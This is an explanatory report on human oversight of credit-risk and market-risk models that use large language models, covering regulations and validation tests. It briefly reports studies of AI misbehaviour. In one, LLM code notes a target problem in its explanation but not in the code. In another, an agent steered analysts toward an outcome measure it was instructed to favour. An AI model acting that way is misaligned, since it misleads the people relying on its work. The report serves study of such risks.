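# Human oversight of credit-risk and market-risk models built on large language models

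## What these models do, and how they can fail without warning

Banks and other lenders use quantitative models to estimate how much they could lose on loans that borrowers may not repay and on investments whose prices may fall. Many now use large language models (LLMs) in some part of that work. An LLM is trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Repeating that prediction lets it answer questions, summarise a set of accounts, write computer code or produce a numerical forecast.

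Model risk is the standard banking term for the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or misused. Human oversight is one of the main defences. People test a model before it is used, review its outputs, and stop or correct it when it goes wrong. LLMs make this harder because they are prone to silent failure, where an error raises no alarm because the system keeps running and its output looks normal.

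### Credit risk and market risk

Credit risk is the risk that a borrower does not repay. A lender that makes thousands of loans knows that some will fail, and it works out the likely cost beforehand from three quantities. The probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that a borrower defaults within a set period, usually a year. The loss given default is the share of the exposure that the lender never recovers, after it has sold any collateral and chased the debt. The exposure is the amount the borrower owes at the time. Multiplying them gives the expected loss:

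Expected loss = PD × loss given default × exposure

Lenders build the expected loss into the interest rate and set money aside for it. They hold capital, which is their owners' money, against losses beyond that amount. If the estimated probability of default (PD) is too low, lenders therefore charge too little interest and set aside too little money.

Market risk is the risk that prices move against what a bank holds, such as shares, bonds, currencies and contracts tied to them. A common measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated share of days, such as 1%. Write L for tomorrow's loss. The 99% one-day VaR is the smallest amount v that satisfies

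P(L > v) ≤ 1%

A bank with a 99% VaR of $10 million should lose more than $10 million on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. How much more, VaR leaves open. The simplest way to calculate it assumes that daily returns follow a bell curve centred on zero, which gives

VaR = 2.33 × daily volatility × portfolio value

Volatility here is the standard deviation of daily returns, a measure of their spread. If returns follow a bell curve, losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days, so a $500 million portfolio with a daily volatility of 1% has a VaR of about $11.6 million. The bank has to forecast tomorrow's volatility, and any error in the forecast causes an error in the VaR.

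### Five jobs, and how far banks have handed them over

The latest official survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), and generative AI, which produces text, code or images, makes up 56% of the systems they reported. Two years earlier, foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI) made up 17% of reported uses, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The growth is large, but its exact size is uncertain. The respondents and the questions changed between the two surveys, and the results describe the firms that took part rather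 than the whole sector, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

The survey also covered agents, systems that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Among the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% have deployed them, mostly to support people's decisions. Only 2% have agents with broad autonomy, and DIGIT reports that no more than 9% expect that within a year they will let agents approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments.

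Those totals cover banks, insurers and investment firms, and they include routine office work as well as risk models. Within credit and market risk, an LLM may do five distinct jobs, which banks have adopted to very different degrees.

Extracting figures from documents is the most modest of the five. The LLM receives a borrower's accounts, bank statements or tax forms and returns revenue, debt and cash flow in fixed fields, which a person or another model then uses. Pedro Machado, a member of the European Central Bank's (ECB's) Supervisory Board, said in his 2026 speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* that banks increasingly use generative AI for legal and document analysis. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, a report by Bagattini, Brière and colleagues on a June 2024 workshop of 38 technology and finance experts, gives bank statements and tax forms as examples of documents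 to extract from. Typical mistakes are taking a figure from last year's column or missing a note that all amounts are in thousands.

Scoring a borrower means producing a probability of default (PD), a risk grade or a recommendation to lend. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) sorts 60 papers from 2020 to 2025 by model design. In some, a smaller language model such as BERT turns free text into risk indicators, and a conventional model built from decision trees combines them with other data. In others, researchers give a GPT-type model a borrower's details, sometimes with a few solved examples, and ask it for the answer. The difference matters to anyone checking the result, because a conventional model calculates its PD from listed inputs by a fixed rule, whereas a PD taken directly from a GPT-type model is generated text.

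Few banks appear to use LLMs for credit scoring. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) covers 13 banks that spoke to supervisors between May and August 2025. Ten used AI for credit scoring, but none used generative AI for it, citing development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report that the banks' scoring models were mainly decision trees, but warn against generalising from so small a sample. The evidence is also self-reported and more than a year old.

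Other published figures are higher than the ECB's zero, but most measure something different. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts credit risk modelling at 54% among risk and compliance applications. Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* cites the 2024 UK survey, which found that 16% of firms were using AI for credit risk assessment and 19% were planning to. Both sets of figures cover all types of AI. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 82% of 300 banking leaders said their organisations already use generative AI "for decision-making", which is harder to reconcile with the ECB's zero. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, took part in that research, and a summary prepared for a loan officer could count as use in decision-making. But 92% of the same respondents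 also reported at least one LLM that someone had developed or was running outside the bank's formal governance. If that is even roughly right, what banks tell their supervisors will leave out some LLM use.

The next use is drafting credit memos, which set out a borrower's business, finances and risks for whoever approves the loan, or explanations for applicants. Drafting in general is well established. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that in a Hong Kong securities regulator's survey of 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026, 30% of institutions already used agents, chiefly for retrieving data, drafting content, developing software and running workflows. It is unclear how much of that drafting consists of credit memos. The error to worry about is a draft that explains a score with a well-written reason that had nothing to do with it.

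An LLM can also write the code that estimates PDs or VaR, or choose among candidate models that people have supplied. Coding agents are among the most widely deployed types in the UK survey, but that category includes all kinds of coding help, and risk models are probably a small part of it. The finished code runs without the LLM, so a mistake such as treating annual volatility as daily, or dropping every borrower whose income field is blank, ends up inside what looks like an ordinary statistical model.

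The use of LLMs to forecast market risk is mainly confined to research. The LLM takes in news or past prices and returns a forecast of volatility, losses or VaR. Bagattini and colleagues list predicting market trends, for risk assessment and other purposes, among the applications that were emerging or being tested in 2024. Some firms have gone further in investing. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports a survey figure cited by ECB president Christine Lagarde, that 5% of asset managers give AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. However, choosing trades is a different task from estimating how much a portfolio could lose, and a bank could use AI for one without the other.

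### Why nothing goes off when the answer is wrong

Ordinary software often stops or shows an error message when its input is bad, such as when a file is missing or a numeric field contains a word. An LLM given a blurred scan of a balance sheet will often return a number anyway, in the right field and format. The lender can add automatic checks, but the obvious ones test only the form of the output. For example, a rule that a probability of default must lie between 0 and 1 will accept 0.02 even if the correct value is 0.03. To catch that error, somebody has to compare the output with information from outside the model.

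The text around a wrong number makes the error harder to notice, because an LLM can write as smoothly about a figure it has misread as about one it has right. It may also explain why the wrong figure makes sense. A junior analyst who cannot make sense of a set of accounts tends to leave signs of it, such as a blank cell, a question in the margin or a vague paragraph. Without such signs, readers who already lean towards accepting a machine's output (automation bias) have little reason to stop and check.

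Errors can also go unnoticed because loan outcomes are known late or never. A PD is a forecast for the coming year, so no one can score it until the year has passed. Banks commonly count a borrower as in default once a payment is 90 days late, so a new loan with monthly payments cannot reach default by that count until its fourth month. When a lender turns down an applicant, no one learns whether they would have repaid, so a model that wrongly rejects good borrowers can keep doing so without those errors showing up as bad loans.

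Some failures start outside the lender. Third parties supply 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey and 53% of those that firms rate as highly material. If a supplier updates its LLM, the same prompt may give different answers even though the lender has changed nothing. This is one form of drift, a change over time in the inputs, the model or the link between inputs and outcomes that makes outputs less accurate. Firms are poorly placed to anticipate it. According to Lewis Silkin, 77% rely on deep technical understanding for systems they built themselves, compared with 24% for systems they bought. Only around half of the full-survey respondents reported ongoing monitoring.

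### Ten thousand loans

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans of $50,000 each, for a total of $500 million. It loses 45% of the exposure when a borrower defaults, and the true probability of default (PD) is 3%. The expected loss on each loan is 0.03 × 0.45 × $50,000, or $675. If an LLM-based score puts the PD at 2%, the calculated expected loss is $450.

| | True PD of 3% | Model's PD of 2% |
|---|---|---|
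| Expected defaults in a year | 300 | 200 |
| Expected loss per loan | $675 | $450 |
| Expected loss on all loans | $6.75 million | $4.5 million |

So $2.25 million of expected loss goes unreported. A lender that sets its interest rates to cover expected loss would charge about 0.45 percentage points a year too little on every loan.

Nothing looks wrong when the loans are made, because a 2% probability of default (PD) is ordinary. The model may even pass a standard test of ranking power, which is how well a score orders borrowers by risk. If it shrinks every borrower's PD by a third, riskier borrowers still get higher PDs than safer ones, so the ranking doesn't change. The error is in the model's calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match the frequencies later observed.

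After a year the lender counts around 300 defaults where it expected 200. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move the count about 14 away from 200, so a gap of 100 is too large to put down to chance. By then, though, the lender may have priced another year's loans with the same model. A small lender with 100 loans might not notice the problem even then, because it would expect two defaults and see about three, a difference that could easily be chance.

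A model can get the total expected loss right and still misprice individual loans. Suppose instead that the model assigns 3% to everyone and the true average is also 3%, but 500 of the borrowers, say those in one struggling industry, have a true PD of 12%. The other 9,500 then have a PD of about 2.5%. The lender's total of $6.75 million is correct, but it has understated expected loss on the 500 risky loans by $2,025 each, or about $1 million in all. It has overstated expected loss on the other loans by the same total, and so overcharged those borrowers. If safer borrowers find cheaper loans elsewhere while risky ones accept the underpriced loans, next year's loan book will be riskier than this year's.

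Market risk gives quicker feedback, though each day yields only one observation. Suppose the model forecasts a daily volatility of 0.8% for the same $500 million portfolio when the truth is 1%. VaR would be $9.3 million instead of $11.6 million. Under the bell-curve assumption, losses would exceed it on about 3% of days instead of 1%, or roughly eight days a year instead of the two or three the bank expected. About half of all months would still pass without one such day, so a risk manager looking at last month's results could easily find nothing wrong.

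### The people who are meant to notice

Developers build the model, or adapt a supplier's LLM by writing its prompts and connecting it to the bank's data. Validators then test, independently of the developers, whether the model is fit for its stated use. Credit officers use the outputs for loan applications, and risk managers use them for portfolios and trading limits. Either may make an override, which is a recorded decision to depart from the model's output. Internal auditors check that the others have done their jobs, for instance that validation took place and that overrides have reasons on file. The supervisor, a public authority such as the ECB for the euro area's largest banks, examines the bank from outside.

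These people can catch different errors. A credit officer with the borrower's accounts open can spot revenue that is a thousand times too small, but has almost no chance of telling a borrower with a 2% probability of default from one with a 3% probability, because among 100 such borrowers the expected difference is a single default. A validator with 10,000 outcomes can measure that difference easily but may never open a loan file. It is therefore important that somebody is responsible for the whole. Machado reported that supervisors keep finding banks where responsibility is split among IT, data scientists, business lines and control functions, with no clear account of who is responsible for what.

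How much people are involved in each decision also varies. A human in the loop approves each output before the bank uses it, while a human on the loop watches the running system and can step in. The 13 banks in the ECB workshops said their credit scoring supports human decisions, except for small retail loans, which they often automate. But at some of these banks, "a human in the loop" meant only an employee who would explain the credit decision if the customer asked.

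## Which model-risk standards apply, and how much oversight a use needs

Suppose the lender with 10,000 loans is a US national bank with $60 billion in assets. It wants an LLM to read each small-business applicant's accounts and return a PD. A credit officer will see the PD alongside the file before deciding on the loan. Before anyone tests the score, the bank must determine which supervisory standards cover it and how much human oversight it needs. In the United States, these are now separate questions. The main guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, while a newer framework for examiners, the supervisors' staff who inspect banks, ranks AI uses by the harm they could do.

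### What the 2011 guidance expected

SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, was the standard reference for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative as long as the output was a number, so an LLM that reads a set of accounts and returns a figure such as 0.02 would have counted.

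Banks still organise validation around the ideas in that document. Conceptual soundness means that a model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. A validator can check each input of a conventional scorecard and ask, for example, why the ratio of debt to revenue has the weight it does. An LLM has no such list of weighted inputs, and its supplier may not disclose its training data. Outcomes analysis, which includes backtesting, compares a model's outputs with what later happened, such as PDs of 2% with an actual default rate of 3%. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as borrowers, products and markets change. For an LLM, it would also have to detect changes the supplier makes.

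Effective challenge depends more on people than on tests. SR 11-7 used the term for critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed. They need the competence to understand the model, incentives that don't depend on its approval and enough influence to make others act. If the head of lending can ignore a validator's finding that the LLM understates default probabilities, the bank has no effective challenge, however good the analysis was.

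### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The joint text is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026; SR 26-2), and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026; Bulletin 2026-13) applies it to national banks. The agencies kept the principles of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring and effective challenge but changed their scope and weight.

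A model is now defined as a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The word "complex" is new, and the definition also excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software not based on such theories. Model risk now means the potential for adverse financial consequences, whereas the 2011 wording covered adverse consequences of any kind. Wrongly rejecting a good applicant therefore counts as model risk only insofar as it costs the bank money.

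The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 text had no such threshold, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) points out. The guidance may still apply to smaller banks if their models are unusually widespread and complex, or if their business goes beyond traditional community banking.

Under the guidance, the effort a bank puts into a model should depend on the model's materiality and inherent risk. Materiality combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) with purpose. Inherent risk rises with complexity, the number of assumptions and weaknesses in the data. The example bank's $500 million loan book is under 1% of its assets, which keeps exposure modest, but the model is used to manage credit risk, which raises its materiality. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year. The new guidance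 leaves the timing to the bank and, in urgent cases, lets it use a model before validation is finished, with limits on use or closer monitoring in the meantime.

The guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. Examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. That threshold is high. In the earlier example, using a PD of 2% instead of 3% understated expected loss by $2.25 million, which would hardly threaten a $60 billion bank, so whether anyone looks for an error of that size depends mostly on the bank.

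However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore the LLM score, from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. The guidance still covers other machine learning. An article in Open Banker argues that any AI producing quantitative estimates is a model and so falls under supervisors' model-risk expectations. The definition supports that argument, but the footnote is more specific. The better reading is that a GPT-type model returning a probability of default meets the definition but is excluded as generative AI.

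The guidance's exclusion of generative AI applies to some uses of LLMs but not others. A PD model built from decision trees is covered. So, most likely, is one whose trees use risk indicators extracted by BERT, because BERT is then classifying text, not generating it. If an LLM copies revenue and debt from the accounts into a conventional scorecard, the scorecard is covered. Testing includes the quality of a model's inputs, so a careful validator will also check the LLM's copying. Risk code written by an LLM is covered like any other code once it implements a statistical model. It is less clear whether the guidance covers an LLM whose developers have replaced its text output with a layer that returns a single probability, because the network is otherwise the same and the guidance doesn't define "generative."

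Oddly, a bank could therefore take a credit score out of the guidance by replacing a model it understands fairly well with one it understands less. If the old model used machine learning, the bank would also give up some accumulated experience. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), for example, sets out practices developed in discussions with banks in a working group convened under an OCC project.

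The OCC previously tied controls to the extent and complexity of a method, whether or not it met the definition of a model. IBM's *The evolution of OCC expectations for model risk management* describes this approach, which was set out in the agency's 2021 handbook for examiners. IBM gives the example of k-means, an algorithm that sorts customers into groups, which a bank might not class as a model but which could cause serious harm when used to rate customers' risk. The OCC rescinded the handbook in April, along with the 2011 guidance.

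### The promised request for information

When the agencies issued the new guidance, they said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. A mid-November account of the regulatory background by the law firm Steptoe covers the April guidance and later frameworks but does not mention a request.

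The agencies have proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on suppliers and other third parties, with comments due by 16 November, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. The proposal matters here because many banks buy their LLMs. It would let banks match their checks on a supplier to the risk that supplier poses, and accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* covers a related FDIC request for information, which concerns examinations of banks' IT, mainly cybersecurity.

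### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The OCC acted first on generative AI. On 4 November it published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework for examiners. "Super Intelligence" is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence, following an executive order, so the term covers ordinary chatbots and does not imply abilities beyond human ones. The OCC prepared the document with AI assistance, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

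The framework has sixteen components in six groups, or pillars. Applied to the example bank's PD score, they might come out like this:

| Pillar | What it covers | For the PD score |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Return a PD; no power to approve or decline |
| Risk | Consequences if an output is unfit for use | Underpriced loans, good applicants refused |
| Control | Safeguards against wrong or unauthorised actions | Officer's approval, data checks, restricted access |
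| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named owner who receives performance reports |
| Resilience | Containing and recovering from failures | A tested way back to the old scorecard |
| Assurance | Evidence that controls keep working | Test results, records, supplier reviews, audit |

Defining the system's purpose comes first because the other checks depend on it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) highlights the suggestion that a bank state a system's boundaries in terms it can test. For example, "Supports credit decisions" is too vague to test, but a bank could check "Returns a probability of default for applications under $250,000 and refers incomplete accounts to an officer" by searching its records for cases that violate it.

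The framework's main principle is that controls should grow with the consequences of failure. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-following agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for ranking a use: the consequence of the decision, its reversibility, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, and provenance, including whether the bank built or bought the system.

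The OCC's ranking has four tiers. Tier 4, the lowest, is for uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1, "critical", is for systems with significant autonomy that can affect customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2, "high".

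Both uses involve the same kind of loan, the same sensitive data and possibly the same LLM, so the difference in tier must come mainly from autonomy and reversibility. A real-time decision reaches the applicant within seconds, and an approval may bind the bank before any employee has seen the file. In assisted underwriting, the bank can still discard a bad recommendation before it affects anyone. That holds only if the officer can and does reject recommendations. An officer who approves everything in effect moves the system up a tier, and National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* notes that the OCC warns against treating oversight as a formality.

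Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that examiners have no fixed formula for combining the factors and no set list of controls for each tier. Two examiners could reasonably place the same use in different tiers. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Law firms still advise their clients to prepare for it, which seems sensible because examiners are likely to ask about the points it covers.

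The framework partly restores what the April footnote removed on validation. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises its position that certain model risk principles may be instructive for generative systems, with the scope, frequency and independence of validation adapted to each use. National Law Review explains that this adaptation is needed because a single validation before launch may reveal little about a system that can answer the same question differently each time, or that runs on a supplier's model that keeps changing.

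### Room to adapt, or a gap for banks to fill

Supporters of the April exclusion point to the pace of change. SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, but a detailed method for validating the LLMs of April 2026 might have been out of date within months, and banks would in practice still have had to follow it. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reports that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical for this reason, but insists that banks must still confront the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

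Some evidence suggests that supervisors are using them. In October, Reuters reported that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how they would shut a system down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). However, the report relies on unnamed sources, and the questions centred on agents in areas such as cybersecurity. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Pape says state supervisors oversee about 79% of US banks.

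Critics say the guidance leaves a gap that each bank has to fill alone. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks, among other things, whether a bank has an auditable inventory of every AI tool its staff use, and who is accountable if an agent's decisions have a disparate impact, meaning they disproportionately harm a protected group. A competent bank can answer those questions itself. It is harder to decide how much evidence is enough, such as whether a validator should run each file through the LLM twice or fifty times, or how far PDs can move after a supplier's update before the bank has to treat the score as a new model. Every bank will choose its own thresholds, and a bank that wants to launch quickly has a reason to choose lenient ones.

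The pace of change is a better reason for not prescribing detailed methods than for exempting LLMs from the principles. Comparing forecasts with outcomes and having someone independent challenge the result make sense however quickly LLMs develop, as the OCC more or less concedes in its November framework. Still, including LLMs in the April guidance would have achieved less than critics may suppose, because no bank can face criticism merely for ignoring that guidance.

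### How other regulators draw the line

CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent, and their treatment of LLMs is a clear example. The UK, Canada and Singapore have all written standards broad enough to cover LLMs.

The UK standard is SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to calculate capital with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways of limiting the risk that remains. It defines a model much as SR 11-7 does, but also allows the output to be qualitative. A PD from an LLM is therefore a model output, and a drafted credit memo could be one too. Banks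 sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity. For AI models, the assessment of complexity can include how explainable the model is and how far its data may be biased. A named senior manager is accountable for the bank's overall model risk management.

Canada's Guideline E-23 covers a wider range of institutions. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods that process input data to generate results. Each model gets a risk rating, based partly on its autonomy and its effect on customers, which determines how much scrutiny it receives. A Canadian bank that launches an LLM score today will probably still be using it when the guideline takes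 effect, so it has good reason to meet the standard now.

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published proposed *Guidelines on AI Risk Management* for consultation. They would apply to AI rather than to models, which avoids the argument over what counts as a model, and would cover generative AI and agents at all types of financial institution. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use on its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Reliance is close to what the OCC means by autonomy. A firm relies less on a score that an officer considers along with five other documents than on a score that decides the loan.

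These standards are all supervisory guidance, and their consequences depend on how firmly each supervisor pursues them. Binding law may also apply, such as the EU's AI Act, which treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, addressed human judgment in credit models before LLMs existed. Its internal-ratings rules apply when a supervisor lets a bank use its own PDs to calculate its required capital. The PD for each grade of borrower must reflect the long-run average of yearly default rates, based on at least five years of data. A PD generated directly by an LLM would not meet that standard unless the bank could tie it to a record of actual defaults. Under the Basel formula for small retail loans, the example bank would need about $25.1 million of capital at a PD of 3% and $23.2 million at 2%, with the same 45%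 loss on default as before. Understating the PD would also cut the capital held against larger losses by $1.9 million.

Under the Basel rules, a scoring model may be the main basis for a rating, but the bank must use enough human judgment to account for relevant information the model leaves out. The bank must have written guidance on how to combine the model's results with human judgment, and procedures for people to review ratings with the model's known weaknesses in mind. It must also record overrides and separately track the performance of loans whose ratings were overridden.

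The Committee had in mind models that use only part of the available information. A scorecard might use a dozen figures, leaving the officer to consider everything else in the file, such as the loss of a major customer. An LLM can read the whole file, so the officer has less information to add and spends more of the time checking whether the LLM interpreted the file correctly, which is a different skill. A bank could follow the Basel wording exactly and still have officers looking for missing facts when the LLM is more likely to have misread a fact it was given.

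### Three uses of the same LLM

Suppose the example bank goes on to use its LLM for three jobs. The LLM drafts credit memos for officers to edit, produces the PD score that officers see before they decide, and runs as an agent that reviews business credit lines every night and raises or lowers the limits without approval. The tiers below are judgments based on the OCC's factors and examples, and the fourth column assumes the bank is within the scope of each standard.

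| Use | April 2026 US guidance | Likely OCC tier | UK, Canada, Singapore | Human control that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo drafter | Outside: generative, and the output is text | 3, or 2 if it recommends a decision | Probably covered, with a low rating | Officer checks the draft against the accounts |
| PD scorer | Outside, despite producing a quantitative estimate | 2 | Covered, with a high rating | Independent validation, then an officer decides each loan |
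| Automatic limit-setter | Outside: generative and agentic | 1 | Covered, with the highest rating | Caps on changes, live monitoring, power to stop it |

The memo drafter looks like the internal drafting tool in the OCC's illustration, but it probably doesn't belong in Tier 4, because it uses borrowers' confidential accounts. Its tier also depends on what the memo contains. A draft that sets out five years of revenue leaves the officer to form a view, but one that ends with "recommend approval" is hard to distinguish from assisted underwriting.

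The choice of standard matters most for the PD scorer. In London or Toronto, its validators would have a supervisory text that covers it. At a US bank, they would work from the bank's own policy, with the OCC's framework as a guide to what an examiner might ask. The simplest course is to validate the score as if the April guidance applied and add tests for LLM-specific problems. That takes more work than the minimum, but a bank that already validates its decision-tree scores has the people and procedures to do it.

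Only the limit-setter acts without anyone's approval, so it has a human on the loop, who monitors its changes, instead of one in the loop, who approves them. Its speed makes errors expensive. If it wrongly raised 10,000 limits by $5,000 in one night, borrowers could draw another $50 million, which at a PD of 3% and a 45% loss on default adds $675,000 of expected loss. The bank can lower the limits the next morning, but it can't easily recover money already drawn. Cutting limits by mistake is no safer, since a business may miss its payroll before anyone restores its credit line. A cap on the total change per night would contain both errors, even if the person watching were slow to notice.

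These classifications can change. Steptoe notes that a change in an agent's authority can alter its risk even if the model stays the same. Suppose a manager facing a backlog adds a rule that declines any application with a PD above 8% before an officer sees it. The LLM, the prompt and the PDs have not changed, but for those applicants the bank has moved from assisted underwriting (Tier 2) to real-time credit decisions (Tier 1). The inventory will still list the score as advisory until somebody updates it.

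## Testing a language-model credit score before it is used

The example bank needs to know whether its LLM produces usable PDs. Its validators have several years of small-business loan records, including the accounts each borrower submitted and whether the borrower defaulted within a year. They can use these records for most of the six tests below. The order of the tests matters because a score that predicts the wrong event can still do well on every later test of that event. If the model fails a test, the bank can repair it, restrict its use or reject it. Validators should set the pass marks before they see any results, because a manager keen to launch the model can more easily dispute them afterwards.

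### Is the score predicting default?

Loan records often contain several yes-or-no outcomes that are easy to confuse. Default usually means 90 days late, whereas delinquency can mean any late payment. Many delinquent borrowers catch up, so a model trained on delinquency will give probabilities of default (PDs) that are too high. Past approval records what an underwriter decided, not whether the borrower would have repaid. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) uses approval as the target for 2.07 million US mortgage applications, of which lenders denied 6.5%. Approval is a suitable target for studying bias in lenders' decisions, but a bank that read such scores as PDs would be measuring how likely past underwriters were to refuse someone, including good borrowers they refused by mistake.

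The period has to match as well. *LendNova* (Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues, 2026) built a credit score from the records of about one million Canadians. It counted a customer as bad if, within 18 months of opening a credit card, the customer fell 90 days behind or the lender wrote off the debt. The target is clear, but it isn't a one-year probability of default (PD). If borrowers default at a steady rate, a one-year PD of 3% corresponds to about 4.5% over 18 months. The target also covers only people who opened a card, so it provides no evidence about applicants lenders turned down.

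A GPT-type model's credit score can be tested only if the prompt specifies an event and a period, for example by asking for the probability that the borrower will be 90 days late on a payment within 12 months. The answer to "How risky is this business, from 0 to 100?" can't be checked against later records because the question specifies neither. Even with a testable prompt, the online textbook chapter *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* warns that an LLM's internal token probabilities are not probabilities of default until someone calibrates them against real defaults.

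When an LLM writes the code for a probability-of-default (PD) model, it may also choose the target, which is the outcome the model predicts. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested how well 11 LLMs choose targets in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In each field, past decisions had changed the recorded outcomes. For example, children whom caseworkers investigated may have received help that lowered their later risk, so their records understate the danger of leaving similar children alone. The researchers checked whether the code in 9,240 responses estimated the risk without intervention.

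Without guidance, the six older models never correctly accounted for how decisions affected outcomes in child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. When given a plain description of this effect, the newer models accounted for it in at least 99% of responses in all three fields. Without guidance, 57% of their child-welfare responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not address it in the code. A validator therefore has to check the code to see which column it predicts and which records it trains on.

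Lending has a similar problem, although Zhang and Coston did not test credit. Suppose officers used to give shaky businesses smaller loans and call them every month, and some survived because of these precautions. A model trained on those records will rate similar applicants as safe, and the bank may then lend to them without the precautions. One remedy is to train only on loans made on standard terms, as long as the recorded data account for why officers treated some borrowers differently.

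People who work closely with an LLM can't be relied on to notice a poor choice of target. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their LLM agent had been randomly instructed to favour. The bank should therefore set the target in writing before anyone opens a coding tool. If testing shows that the model predicts the wrong target, the bank can usually correct it by changing the prompt or the outcome column, then start testing again. If the bank has only approval records, it should refuse to use the score as a probability of default (PD).

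### Does it rank borrowers better than a simple model?

The usual measure of ranking power is the area under the curve (AUC). Take every possible pair of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, and count how often the defaulter had the higher PD:

AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / (defaulters × repayers)

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is about 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. An LLM that answers only in round numbers, such as 2% or 5%, will produce many ties, and each tie between a borrower who defaults and one who doesn't counts as half a correct ranking.

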